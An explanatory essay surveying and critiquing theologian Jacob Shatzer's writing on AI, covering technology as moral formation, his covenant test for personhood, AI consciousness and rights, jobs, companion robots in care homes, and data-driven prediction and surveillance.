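# Jacob Shatzer's writing on artificial intelligence for evangelical readers

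## Who is Jacob Shatzer, and how does he think technology changes people?

Jacob Shatzer is an American theologian and ethicist who writes and speaks about technology, including artificial intelligence, for Christian readers. According to his staff profile, Union University's *Jacob Shatzer*, he is Provost and Vice President for Academic Affairs and Professor of Theological Studies at Union, a Christian university in Jackson, Tennessee. He earned his first degree there, trained at Southern Baptist Theological Seminary and completed a doctorate at Marquette University. He returned to Union to teach in 2017, and Union University (2024) announced his promotion to provost, effective 1 July that year. He is also an ordained Southern Baptist minister, according to his publisher's author page, IVP Academic's *Jacob Shatzer*.

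Many of Shatzer's readers belong to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, or to the wider evangelical world. The convention's public policy body, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" in April 2019. Christianity Today (2019) reported that the signatories deny that the use of AI is "morally neutral". Shatzer also denies that technology in general is morally neutral.

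Shatzer's work assumes some Christian doctrine, including the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own likeness. Christians call this the image of God and commonly base human dignity on it. Shatzer also draws on theological anthropology, the part of doctrine that deals with what a human being is. He contrasts this doctrine with transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to change human beings fundamentally. He describes transhumanism as the process and posthumanism, a further stage of human evolution, as the goal.

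Two claims run through what he has written: that technology shapes the people who use it, and that being a person is a gift from God which no machine can acquire by matching human abilities. The claim about shaping came first, in articles on virtual worlds and robots. His main writing and talks on AI and neighbouring subjects are these:

- 2013: Shatzer's *A Posthuman Liturgy?* (2013), an article in *The New Bioethics* on virtual reality and robots in health care.
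- 23 June 2018: CBHD's *Robots, Leisure, and Being Human* (2018), a talk for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity. A related article followed in *Ethics & Medicine* in 2019.
- 8 January 2019, a date given by Mind Matters (2020): The Gospel Coalition's *New Year, New You?*, an article on the appeal of transhumanism.
- April 2019: Shatzer's *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2019), his one book on the subject.
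- 29 April 2019: an interview with John Stonestreet on the BreakPoint (2019) podcast.
- 15 May 2019: a review of Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* for Front Porch Republic.
- Spring 2021: Shatzer's *Fake and Future "Humans"* (2021), an article on AI and personhood in the *Southwestern Journal of Theology*.
- 2021: an interview about the book, Schuurman's *About Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2021), for *Christian Scholar's Review*.
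- Undated: an episode of the Christ and Culture podcast that touches on AI, and a Pilgrim Radio interview on transhumanism, apparently from October 2022.

Union University lists nothing by him on AI after 2021 and no article for the ERLC, though he gave a paper at the ERLC Research Institute in 2019. All his writing on AI that carries a date therefore predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. He has kept some connection to the subject. The Center for Faith and Culture's *Jacob Shatzer* billed him as respondent to every speaker at a February 2024 conference on personhood, whose themes included technology. A reviewer for the Center for Pastor Theologians (2024) was still recommending the book to readers as one of the best sourcebooks on transhumanism.

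### How tools shape their users

The book's first chapter, "Technology and Moral Formation", contains Shatzer's fullest argument that technology shapes people. Moral formation is the gradual shaping of what a person loves, wants and does, largely through habit.

Shatzer defines technology broadly, as any tool that people make to reach a goal. Hammers and eyeglasses count, although in everyday speech the word now means digital gadgets. People build purposes into the tools they make, and those purposes remain when somebody else uses the tool, drawing that person towards some ways of acting and away from others. Shatzer calls this a tool's "governing logic" and says of tools, "We make them; they make us." He therefore thinks users should ask what sort of person years of using a technology will make them, as well as whether to use it now.

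The book applies this to AI in a passage that Eric Gossett, who teaches mathematics and computer science, highlighted in his 2020 review for *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*. Shatzer thinks people who get used to weak AI, the kind built for particular tasks, learn to value convenience over dealing with one another. Gossett writes that someone who likes giving orders to a voice assistant may come to want a robot assistant, which never has a bad day and never argues. He adds that most of his students at first reject the idea that tools are not neutral.

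Shatzer draws on the philosopher James K. A. Smith to explain why routines have such power over people. Smith's *Cultural Liturgies* trilogy develops Augustine's view that human beings are lovers before they are thinkers. Smith argues that everyone aims at some picture of the good life, often without putting it into words, and that habits dispose people to act for the sake of it. Bodily routines instill this picture through the imagination, by which Smith means the way a person takes in the world before reflecting on it.

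Smith distinguishes thin habits, such as flossing, which barely affect what people love, from thick habits, which carry meaning and help to make people who they are. The line between the two can shift, and Shatzer illustrates this with exercise, which one person may do to have many years with a family and another to become attractive enough to leave a spouse. Smith uses "liturgy" to mean a ritual practice that trains a person's deepest desires, and "secular liturgy" to mean a non-religious routine that trains desires as worship does. One of his examples is the shopping mall, where visitors may reject consumerism as an idea and still learn, by walking round and buying things, to expect happiness from the next purchase.

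That gives Shatzer a mechanism, but he still needs to know which desires digital technology trains. He turns to *The Listening Heart* by A. J. Conyers, a theologian whose essays he had edited. The book is about vocation, the sense that God calls people and that their lives are an answer. A call has to come from someone, it is often to something the hearer does not want, and obeying it nearly always brings hardship. Conyers thinks modern societies have lost this sense and celebrate the unlimited human will instead. People then seek knowledge to master things, and community suffers because a person bent on control has no reason to listen.

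Conyers says the right response to a call is "attention", by which he means more than concentration. A furniture maker who attends to the craft pursues excellence and beauty, while one who works mainly for the money is distracted, even if he concentrates hard.

Shatzer combines the ideas of Smith and Conyers in what he calls a "liturgy of control," meaning technological habits that train people to want mastery over their lives and surroundings. He describes a circle in which people assume that being fully human means being in control, so technology that offers control seems to make them more human, and they want more of it. The control may be partly imaginary. Shatzer quotes the journalist Tony Reinke on users who flick through feeds and feel in charge while an industry steers them. Andy Crouch, who reviewed the book for Christianity Today in April 2019, thought the liturgy of control was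 its most helpful contribution. He wrote that it shows Christians, too, have already taken up habits that prepare them to accept transhumanist promises.

Shatzer cannot be condemning all control, because one of the two biblical passages he uses as a standard is Genesis 1–2, where God tells human beings to fill, subdue and rule the earth. He reads this as ruling on God's behalf. The other passage is Jesus's command to love God and neighbour. A tool meets his standard if it helps a community towards a good that the tool itself does not define. His example of a tool that fails is email at a communitarian business, described by one of its members, John Rhodes. Email was efficient, but after the business adopted it, staff talked face to face less often and misunderstood each other more.

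### Why digital tools are a special case

Shatzer accepts that ploughs and printing presses also shaped people, but he gives three reasons for thinking that digital technology is "a very different game".

The most concrete change is constant access. Children could once get away from a bully by going home, but a phone takes that refuge away. Shatzer also cites Adam Alter's *Irresistible*, which reports that adults spent an average of 18 minutes a day on their phones in 2008 and two hours and 48 minutes in 2015.

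His next reason is addiction. Someone prone to alcoholism can give up alcohol, but many jobs require email, so abstaining completely from digital technology is much harder. Shatzer reports three views of what people are addicted to, without choosing among them: the devices, information, or, as the essayist Alan Jacobs suggests, other people, whom users hope to reach through the machine. He has stronger evidence that companies intend to make their products habit-forming. Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a guide for product designers, openly teaches companies to build habits because habits are worth money.

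Finally, he argues that digital technology is unusually good at making "technological people", who give up human ends for technological ones. He sees a sign of this in people who buy another gadget to fix the trouble their gadgets cause.

I would not give these reasons equal weight, a reader might say, and the reader would be right.

Access and addiction are differences of degree that researchers can measure. The claim that technology makes technological people is the chapter's conclusion, so it cannot also count as separate support for that conclusion.

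### How good is the evidence?

Much of the chapter's evidence comes from popular science. Shatzer relies on Nicholas Carr, who wrote the 2008 *Atlantic* essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" and then *The Shallows*; on the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's *Mind Change*; and on the cyberpsychologist Mary Aiken's *The Cyber Effect*. He sometimes states their findings more firmly than they do. In the sentence he quotes, Greenfield writes that the brain "could be changing" in response to a new environment. A few lines later, Shatzer says that social networking, gaming and search engines lead to "real neurological changes". Learning anything changes the brain, so even the firmer claim wouldn't show whether these changes are large, lasting and bad for people.

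Shatzer acknowledges that the research was thin. He quotes Aiken's warning that anyone who wants hard evidence about early digital activity must wait "another ten or twenty years", until researchers have followed children as they grow up. She published that in 2016, so the evidence would arrive between 2026 and 2036. Shatzer replies that formation is happening now and that, if these technologies have the power they seem to have, waiting is too risky. This is a reasonable case for caution, since parents make decisions about phones without waiting for twenty-year studies. But the argument depends on the technologies having that power, and the urgency of the question is not evidence that they do.

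Shatzer describes one experiment more fully, a British study of 142 people in which half had a conversation in a room with a smartphone and half in a room without one. Those near a phone showed less empathy and trust, though nobody used it. Shatzer takes the result from a *Wall Street Journal* article by Carr and invites readers to imagine how much worse things get when someone is typing. As he reports it, the study covers only a single conversation, which is too short to show a change in character.

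Such studies also measure concentration, while Shatzer wants to draw a conclusion about the desire for control. He cites several writers who think the internet damages concentration, then explains that Conyers means something else by attention. Even if the worst findings about concentration held up, they wouldn't establish a link with control, because how well people concentrate may have little to do with how much they want mastery. Evidence for a liturgy of control would have to show, for example, that heavy users come over the years to prefer relationships they can manage, or warm to human enhancement. The chapter cites no study of that kind. Its support for the link with control comes from Conyers, whose book, as Shatzer says, "does not address technology at all", and from writers who share the diagnosis. Shatzer is accordingly tentative about the last step, and ends the chapter by asking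 whether technology is shaping people to pursue transhumanism, or at least to be more interested in it.

### What reviewers objected to

Evangelical reviewers mostly accepted the argument. The Baptist Standard's review (2019) called Shatzer a "myth buster" for attacking the belief that tools are neutral. The Lutheran pastor John Bombaro went further in his 2020 review for *Modern Reformation*. He described posthumanism as an agenda and a rival to Christianity, and wrote that data-collecting devices "make disciples of tech".

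Joseph Kimmel, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, objected to this way of talking in the most substantial criticism of the book, published by Reading Religion in September 2020. Kimmel thinks Shatzer treats loose collections of ideas, such as "the logic of technology", as unified things with aims of their own, and then sets them against an equally unified "Christian" way. He argues that transhumanism covers many views, and that some of what it supports, such as implanting a medical device to relieve suffering, may suit Christian values very well. Nor, he says, does a smartphone need to carry a transhumanist message about what human beings are. Kimmel acknowledges that Shatzer sometimes sees this, since Shatzer recommends using technology carefully rather than rejecting it, but he wants the distinction made explicit.

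In his article for The Gospel Coalition, Shatzer reasonably separates therapy from enhancement. He says eyeglasses or a replacement for a lost tooth do not make anyone a transhumanist. A medical implant that restores health would also seem to count as therapy.

The point about smartphones is harder to answer, and Shatzer's own example of exercise makes it harder still. In that example, the same activity serves devotion in one person's life and betrayal in another's, depending on what each person wants. Yet he closes the chapter with a quotation from Rhodes to the effect that a technology's outcome depends less on the user's intent than on the technology's structure. Intent can matter more for some tools and structure for others; a slot machine, for example, leaves its user fewer choices than a notebook does. But then someone has to show how much structure determines the outcome for each tool,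 which a general logic of technology cannot do.

In a 2021 article, Shatzer put the claim more carefully. He wrote that even if technology were neutral on its own, people always encounter it within a culture that carries values. (This was probably not a reply to Kimmel's review, since he was consulting websites for the article in June 2020, before the review appeared.) This version is easier to defend because it assumes only that companies profit from habits, for which Eyal's book is direct evidence, and that customers already value convenience. It doesn't require a phone to have purposes built into it. It also claims less. If the values lie in the culture around a device, a community with other values might use the same device and be formed differently, which is roughly what Rhodes's business was trying to do.

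Andrew Sloane, an Australian Old Testament scholar, made a related complaint in his 2022 review. He found the book useful but largely negative about technology, and thought some of its arguments needed more work. He wanted to hear how Christians might use these tools well, and mentioned online games whose players had formed groups for discipleship (learning to follow Christ). Smith's theory seems to support Sloane here. If repeated practice trains love, a good practice carried on through a screen should train it too, unless something about screens prevents this. Shatzer's worries about distraction and the loss of face-to-face company suggest what might prevent it, but he would need to show that those harms outweigh the good in cases like Sloane's.

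Sloane was also surprised that a book with "the image of God" in its title has no sustained treatment of theological anthropology. Shatzer admits in the first chapter that his few paragraphs on Genesis and the great commandment fall short of one. In the 2021 article, he returned to the question of what a human being is and proposed telling a person from a machine by whether it can make or break a covenant with God.

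## Can an artificial intelligence be a person?

Shatzer proposes the covenant test only on the last pages of "Fake and Future 'Humans'". The fake humans of the title are AI systems, and the future humans are the people transhumanists hope to become. He starts from an inconsistency in how people talk about machines and themselves. They treat intelligence as a fixed human trait that a machine can also have, so they call a thermostat "smart" and give a digital assistant a name. Yet many treat being human as something each person may define, and they take offence if anyone applies a category they haven't chosen. Shatzer thinks technology enthusiasts do this more deliberately. They need "intelligence" to have a definite meaning, but a definite meaning for "human" would hinder their project of surpassing humanity.

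The natural reply is that "intelligence" can simply describe what a system does. In *Why the precautionary principle may require us to give rights to AI* (Prospect, 2022), the philosopher Julian Baggini treats a system's intelligence as its ability to solve problems by itself. Someone who uses the word that way can call a thermostat intelligent and still think human nature is open to revision. Shatzer himself defines AI by what it can do, saying that people can teach or program a narrow AI to do something and a general AI to do anything.

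Shatzer is more convincing about the word "person". Anyone who expects conscious machines has to say whether they would be persons, and anyone who hopes to live on inside a computer has to say whether the result would be the same person. A definition of problem-solving settles neither question. But Shatzer also claims that secular thinkers cannot supply a solid definition of a person, partly because they refuse to let God speak and partly because they resist the idea of a fixed essence. The second reason does not fit some leading transhumanists. In an extract from her book *Artificial You* published by Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider explains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think the pattern of computation in the brain is what is essential to a person. On this view, the person survives even if the body changes completely, as long as the pattern remains.

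Schneider thinks that having the same brain pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person, and she takes her example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and copy its pattern into an android. He expects to wake up as the android. Instead he climbs out of the scanner still with his tumour, while a copy of him begins a new life. Both have the same pattern, but only one of them can be Jake. Schneider calls this the reduplication problem. If she adds the condition that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time, Jake is the dying man, and uploading hasn't saved him.

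Shatzer asks whether copying a person would result in two persons or a clone, but doesn't answer. The question matters for his own account, because a covenant needs someone who remains the same person long enough to keep or break it. If a company copies a man who has taken a vow, it is unclear which of the two owes what he promised. Schneider reaches the same problem without appealing to God. Shatzer declines to discuss her account of personhood because it would take him "too far afield", and in the next paragraph he says that secular accounts fail.

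Some transhumanists are Christians, and Shatzer takes them seriously because evangelicals may find them persuasive. The Christian Transhumanist Association affirms that using technology will help people who follow Christ "become more human". Many of its sympathisers describe human beings as co-creators with God. Shatzer sides with Jeffrey Bishop, who argues that this language hides a utilitarian calculation foreign to Christianity. He also links transhumanism with the desire for control, as in his account of the liturgy of control. Yet the association cites the command to love God and neighbour, which is one of the standards in Shatzer's book. The two sides therefore need to argue about whether a particular enhancement serves that love, a question that Bishop's objection to the movement's underlying philosophy doesn't answer.

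### The covenant test

Shatzer's "quick litmus test" for personhood is the ability to make or break a covenant, a binding relationship between God and persons. He restates this as the ability to live in obedience or disobedience to the Triune God, the Christian God who is Father, Son and Holy Spirit. By this test an atheist is as much a person as a saint, because disobedience also counts.

The second wording also covers angels, who in Christian teaching can obey God or rebel, so it allows for persons who are not human. Shatzer says angels fit this wording without anyone having to work out whether God has a covenant with them.

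He prefers this to a list of abilities because he thinks AI might match many of the items on any list. That was a reasonable guess in 2021 and is now easier to support. The Christian essay *The Image of God in a Sci-Fi World* cites a study at the University of California San Diego in which GPT-4.5 did better than real humans at seeming human. (The essay's writer denies that this shows thinking, since a perfect mask wouldn't turn its wearer into Richard Nixon.)

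Shatzer concludes that God gives personhood to those he calls into relationship with himself, and that human beings can acknowledge this gift but cannot create it.

This won't persuade someone who already believes that a sufficiently able machine would be a person. Such a reader can agree that AI might match the list and conclude that it might be a person. Shatzer could have made the better argument that a demanding list also excludes some human beings, whereas nobody has to qualify for personhood if it is a gift. The philosopher Brian Cutter notes in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* that theories about which bodies have souls face a similar difficulty, because a high threshold of ability could exclude infants and people with severe mental disabilities.

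The article ends with Jesus's question to his disciples, "But who do you say that I am?" Shatzer grants that an AI might answer with facts or repeat statements that sound like praise. But he writes that only a person can "give and live by" the disciple Thomas's words to the risen Jesus, "My Lord and My God."

### A chatbot and an infant

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Jesus is and the chatbot prints Thomas's confession, while a three-month-old girl lies in a cot beside the screen. The chatbot's part in this is plausible. In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, the theologian Marius Dorobantu (2024) recalls a Google chatbot that mentioned God and called itself a "spiritual person", which helped convince an engineer in 2022 that it was sentient.

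Shatzer holds that the printed words are not enough, because a person must also live by them. But an infant doesn't live by them either, since she can't confess anything, keep a promise or rebel. If "can" refers to present ability, both the infant and the chatbot fail the test.

Shatzer would hardly accept that. A possible way out is his statement that personhood comes from God's call, which would make the infant's response irrelevant. A defender could cite Genesis 17, where God's covenant with Abraham includes eight-day-old boys, who cannot consent. But inclusion in a covenant can't be sufficient for personhood, because in Genesis 9 God also makes a covenant with every living creature on Noah's ark, including birds and livestock.

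Perhaps the infant counts, and a sparrow doesn't, because she belongs to a kind of creature that normally grows up to obey or disobey God. Cutter considers a similar requirement that a being have the natural potential to develop the relevant abilities. Such a condition correctly includes the infant and excludes the sparrow, but it makes the answer depend on abilities again. It also doesn't settle whether the chatbot counts, unless we already know that systems of its kind can never obey or disobey God.

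### Can anyone apply the test?

Watching how a machine behaves won't show whether it is conscious. Dorobantu (2022) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* that every test we can conceive of for consciousness in AI measures competence and outward behaviour.

Schneider has tried to design a better test. In her AI Consciousness Test, researchers keep a system from learning much about consciousness and then ask it, for example, whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. If it handles such questions easily, they conclude that it is conscious. David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem". Anyone who suspects that a machine could behave cleverly without being conscious should suspect the same of a machine that passes, and the test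 is unnecessary for everyone else.

The covenant test has the same problem. If engineers put the chatbot in a robot body and it spent forty years feeding the hungry and saying prayers, someone open to machine persons would say it was living by the confession. Shatzer could say it was still only reciting the confession, and his test would not show which of them was right.

If human beings can only acknowledge personhood, Shatzer may be defining what a person is rather than offering a way to detect one. That would partly answer the charge of circularity, because a definition can be correct even if nobody can check who satisfies it. However, he introduces his proposal as a way to know a person when we "see" one. Litmus paper is useful because anyone can read the colour, whereas applying his test requires already knowing whether something is a person.

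Shatzer's argument also gives little help to people who don't share his theology. A judge who has to decide whether an AI system may own property can't ask whether God has called it. Shatzer can fairly reply that he is writing for Christians in a theological journal, and that they need a doctrine of humanity to guide their own conduct. But the same article urges them to work for the common good in how their societies use technology. To do that on the legal status of machines, they would need to give their neighbours a reason that doesn't depend on the covenant, and he doesn't supply one.

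### Could God make a machine a person?

A Christian could accept everything Shatzer says about the gift and still wonder why God would never give it to a machine. In his paper, Cutter assumes substance dualism, the view that human beings have immaterial souls, and supposes that engineers eventually build an AI that works much as a human does. He argues that, on those assumptions, we should put the chance that some AI systems will have souls at more than about one in four.

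One of his arguments concerns aliens made of green goo. If they had language, art and governments, someone who believed in human souls shouldn't dismiss the idea that the aliens had souls too. An AI also resembles us in behaviour and organisation but is made of different material, so anyone who takes the idea of alien souls seriously but dismisses the idea of AI souls has to find a relevant difference between the two.

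Cutter argues that an AI could not lack a soul merely because people made it. He imagines scientists who assemble a human embryo molecule by molecule and bring it to birth, and thinks it very plausible that the child would have a soul. He quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the builders of such machines would be like parents, "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

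Shatzer's remark that we cannot create personhood doesn't answer this argument, because on his view parents can't create it either, and their children are persons. He also counts angels as persons, which makes the problem harder because it shows that God gives personhood to beings very unlike us.

Cutter conjectures that God can be relied on to provide a soul whenever a physical system is suitably organised. Shatzer can reply that his account gives no reason to expect this, since no set of abilities obliges God to call anyone. He could add that the Bible describes God's dealings with humans and angels but doesn't mention machines. This gives a Christian good reason to doubt that a chatbot is a person, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

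Shatzer asks whether replicating human capabilities would make an AI or a copied brain into a person and answers, "I do not think so." This wording is suitably careful, because it leaves open the possibility that God could give a machine personhood for other reasons. The contrast with Thomas in the next paragraph goes further, because it assumes that the AI is not a person.

### Accounts of the image of God

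Theologians face a similar choice when they explain the image of God, because Genesis hardly defines it. Dorobantu's 2022 survey describes several accounts.

For many centuries most theologians held an ability-based view, in which the image of God is the human intellect or one of its powers, such as reason or language. The theory of evolution made this view harder to defend by showing that human abilities differ less from those of other animals than people had supposed. AI makes it harder still by matching some of those abilities.

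On a role-based account, the image of God is the task of caring for the world on God's behalf. The theologian and computer scientist Anne Foerst concludes that a sufficiently intelligent robot could take up this task and so bear the image. Karen O'Donnell also thinks advanced AI might have a legitimate claim to the image. An infant is not yet caring for anything, so a defender of this account would have to say that she has received the task before she can perform it.

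Relational accounts hold that the image of God consists in relationship, above all with God. Noreen Herzfeld, who also works in theology and computer science, favours this view and thinks AI will never be capable of authentic relationship. Jordan Wales says personhood requires consciousness and an inner life. Dorobantu doubts that even consciousness would be enough. A conscious machine might have complete access to its own memory and experience time thousands of times more slowly than we do, and he isn't sure that anything so strange would be a person.

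Shatzer's book relied on the role God gives human beings in Genesis, but his article is closest to the relational view. Herzfeld's case against AI depends on the prediction that machines will never be able to do a certain thing, which could turn out to be false. Shatzer can avoid that prediction because in his account the relationship begins with God's call. This also protects the infant's status as a person, but has the drawback that nobody can observe the call.

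### Schneider's case for precaution

Shatzer reports that Schneider applies the precautionary principle when we don't know whether an AI is conscious. She argues that if we have any reason to believe it is, we should extend to it the same rights as other sentient beings. She also wants developers to take great care not to create consciousness, and to limit their work for that reason. Shatzer moves on to transhumanism without saying whether she is right.

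The principle sounds more permissive in Shatzer's summary than in Schneider's own account. In a passage quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her book *Artificial You*, she says that an AI which passes her test should receive "appropriate legal protections". But in a Big Think talk, also titled *Artificial You*, she excludes from the test machines with pre-programmed answers and systems whose makers have fed them data on how to respond.

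Reciting Thomas's confession would therefore do nothing to make the chatbot a person. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, a post from November 2025, Schneider says that chatbots claim to be conscious because developers have trained them on what humans write about consciousness. She adds that her test can't be used to exclude anyone, since a human being who doesn't speak would fail it. She and Shatzer therefore agree that what the chatbot says proves nothing, and that the infant shouldn't be excluded because she can't speak.

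They disagree about harder cases. Schneider's post describes a "Grey Zone" of systems whose consciousness nobody can yet confirm or rule out, including computers built to mimic the brain closely. She wants people to consider the welfare of any system that is plausibly sentient. Schwitzgebel's 2026 draft *AI and Consciousness* predicts that companies will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

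Shatzer could accept part of this without giving up the covenant test. A dog can suffer, and people have duties towards it, though it isn't a person by his standard. He could say the same of a conscious machine and support rules against making it suffer, while denying it the rights of a human being. Baggini likewise thinks being able to suffer is not enough to entitle something to the respect we owe to human life.

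Giving rights to an unconscious machine as a precaution would restrict the people who own it or want to switch it off. Denying rights to a machine that is a person would mean using a person as a tool. Shatzer doesn't weigh these risks against each other, but his view makes the comparison hard to avoid. If God alone gives personhood, and no behaviour can prove or disprove that he has given it, then Christians who meet a Grey Zone machine will have to decide how to treat it without knowing whether it is a person.

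## What does he say AI does to work, relationships, privacy and war?

The 2021 article gives more pages to how AI affects humans than to whether a machine could be a person. On these practical subjects, Shatzer relies heavily on secular books, most of them two or three years old when he wrote, and he often repeats their forecasts without saying how much he believes them. His own conclusions are short and mostly moral, and some would hold even if the forecasts turned out wrong.

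### Work

Shatzer discusses jobs under the heading "I am data; I am my work". He mainly fears that people will come to think of themselves as less than they are.

Shatzer cites Andrew Yang, who had recently run for president, for the gloomy view of employment. Yang argues in *The War on Normal People* that the economy is making it harder for people with less education to support themselves, and he links unemployment to drug abuse, domestic violence and depression. Shatzer quotes his line that "humans need work more than work needs us." Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who wrote *AI Superpowers*, expects highly trained workers to suffer too, and sooner than most experts thought.

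Shatzer contrasts them with writers who expect people and machines to work together. The historian David Mindell rejects as myths the beliefs that machines progress steadily away from human involvement, that they will replace human workers, and that they will end up fully autonomous. Malcolm Frank, Paul Roehrig and Ben Pring don't think a single teacher or nurse will lose a job to AI, and they predict that people in such professions will come to see it as a "trusted colleague".

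Shatzer doesn't choose between these forecasts. He says collaboration would raise its own questions about what work means, and that people must be better prepared not to reduce their humanity or their "primary identities" to their work. He agrees with Byron Reese, author of *The Fourth Age*, who thinks people get confused when they ask which jobs robots will take before asking what humans are. That is sensible advice about what a job should mean to someone, but economists can count jobs without a theory of human nature.

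In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers held steady or grew. The losses came mainly where AI does tasks for people rather than helping people do them. The study can't rule out every other cause, but the pattern remained after the economists accounted for what was happening at each firm.

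Shatzer cites Brynjolfsson, among others, for the collaborative view. Brynjolfsson's study suggests that experienced workers have so far had something like collaboration with AI, while people trying to start a career have faced something closer to replacement. The finding also fits Lee's view better than Yang's, since young programmers don't lack education.

Shatzer's advice about identity holds whichever forecast comes true. Someone who lives for her job is in trouble if she loses it, and perhaps even if she keeps it. But the advice does little for a 23-year-old who can't get a first job and so has never had one to build her identity on. She needs an income and somebody willing to train her. Shatzer quotes Yang's account of the harm but doesn't discuss the remedy Yang proposes, a universal basic income. Shatzer also can't treat work as incidental to human life, because he reads Genesis as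 giving human beings a task. He would have to say that a person can lose a job and still have a calling, which seems right but doesn't replace the lost income.

Shatzer's most useful remark about work is about his own job. He told Schuurman that advising software can produce a student's schedule for the next semester very efficiently, which tempts him to spend less time getting to know the student. He is still thankful for the software. This is the kind of collaboration the optimists describe, in which the professor keeps his job and gets more done. But the student may get less of his attention, and employment figures would not show that loss.

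### Robot carers and companions

In *A Posthuman Liturgy?*, Shatzer considered how robots in health care shape people as moral agents, and how that might affect whether people pursue a posthuman future. In the first chapter of his book, which reuses parts of the article, he treats whether robotic caregivers harm patients as a straightforward question and adds a less obvious one about what such technologies teach people to love. On this view, a robot that is safe for patients could still do harm through what it teaches people to love.

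The fullest example is in the book's eighth chapter, "Who Is Real?" Joey Cochran's review for the Center for Pastor Theologians summarises its discussion of robotic seals that nursing homes give to elderly residents. Families increasingly see the old as "others" and neglect them, and the robot gives them the company they lack. Residents may come to think of it as a better companion than a human being, because it is reliable and seems to accept them unconditionally. The robot also frees human carers from the "burden" of looking after people at the end of life, which in Cochran's account leaves the carers emotionally poorer and helps everyone avoid thinking about death.

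The argument is stronger about carers than about residents. Habits take years to form, and a ninety-year-old woman with dementia may not have enough time for a toy seal to change what she loves, but her grandchildren and the nursing staff do. If they learn that a machine can sit with the dying, they may expect one to do so at the next death, and eventually at their own.

Researchers could test whether they do learn this by counting how often relatives visit before and after the robot arrives, and comparing homes that have robots with similar homes that don't. If visits fall, that supports Shatzer's argument. If they stay the same, the seal is company for someone who would otherwise have been alone, and it's hard to see why she should do without it.

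Some companion robots are also designed to put people in touch with each other. Carnegie Mellon University's *Companion Robots Help Elderly Feel Less Lonely* describes ElliQ, an AI companion already in thousands of older adults' homes. Robots of this kind can remind people to take medicines, run bingo games, and suggest and place calls to relatives. If a robot gets a widower to call his daughter, it isn't obvious that using it will lead him to prefer machines.

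Sloane complained that the book considers market forces when it discusses social media but not when it discusses other technologies. His example was altering the body, but the complaint matters for care homes too. A manager who buys a robot seal so that staff have more time to talk with residents is using it very differently from one who buys the same seal to employ fewer staff.

Shatzer's worries about companionship extend beyond old people. According to the blog Bob on Books, the chapter calls to mind attachments to things such as Pokémon and Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s. Gossett highlights Shatzer's less familiar argument that social media and virtual worlds seem to widen people's circles, but users often choose company of their own age, income and opinions. Shatzer thinks this prepares them to welcome a brain enhancement that would remove unwanted people from view, much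 as a spam filter removes unwanted email. The device is fanciful, but the habit of choosing similar company is easy to recognise. A chatbot that adapts to its user takes that habit further, because the user no longer needs another person, even a like-minded one.

If companion robots relieve loneliness without driving anyone away, as the more hopeful view holds, then Shatzer is wrong to predict that people will come to prefer machines. This would not undermine his belief that families owe their old people company, which doesn't depend on how well the robots work. If personhood is a gift from God, a resident who can no longer hold a conversation is still fully a person, and her son still has a reason to visit.

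### People as data

Shatzer warns that companies will sell people data about themselves as though it showed who they "really are". He thinks such data can be enlightening and do great good, but in the 2021 article he insists that "a human person will always exceed what can be recorded as data", because people are more than bodies with chemical reactions.

A materialist would reject that reason but could still accept the conclusion, because records contain only what somebody chose to measure and describe the past, while a person can change. In a footnote, Shatzer cites Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger's fear that technology can turn its users into simple, programmable machines. If they are right, the data will describe people better every year because people will become simpler.

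A business can also profit from a very incomplete picture of its customers. Shatzer takes an example from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who describe AI as a way of making prediction cheap. Once Amazon can guess well enough what customers want, it could send goods before anyone orders them and pay for the returns. It could do this without understanding its customers, as long as it guessed right often enough for the extra sales to cover the cost of its mistakes.

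Shatzer describes how a computer program can find patterns in the records of past criminal cases, including the verdicts, and apply them to new people. Police use such programs to decide where to patrol, and courts use them to estimate whether a person will offend again. The problem with such a program, he writes, is that "no one knows how it works." It might rely on race, or on facts that stand in for race, and if it is too complex for anyone to understand, he sees no way to judge the ethics of its decisions.

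That goes too far, because an auditor who can't see inside a program can still run thousands of old cases through it and count how often it wrongly marks black and white defendants as likely to reoffend. Some programs are closed because a company owns them, and a court or legislature could change that. Shatzer quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who asks whether society should accept only algorithms it can look inside, even if taking them away from their owners made them less effective and crime rose. He leaves her question open and wonders whether such regulation would stop development and profit.

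His objection is stronger when considered from the defendant's position. An audit can show that a program is fair on average, but it can't show a defendant why he got a high score, so he has nothing to dispute. If engineers learn to explain these systems fully, that complaint will no longer apply. The warning about data still will, because a judge could understand every step of the calculation and still treat the score as a full description of the defendant.

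### Zuboff and the watching neighbours

In May 2019, Shatzer reviewed Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a book about the business of collecting data, for Front Porch Republic. Zuboff starts with a harmless practice, in which an online company records what its users do to improve its service. Google and others soon had far more records than they needed for this, and they discovered that the "behavioral surplus" could help them predict what people would do next. Such predictions are lucrative because a business that can foresee behaviour can also try to change it. In Shatzer's example, Google might use a little of the data to improve Gmail, and the rest to refine advertising and train AI to answer questions.

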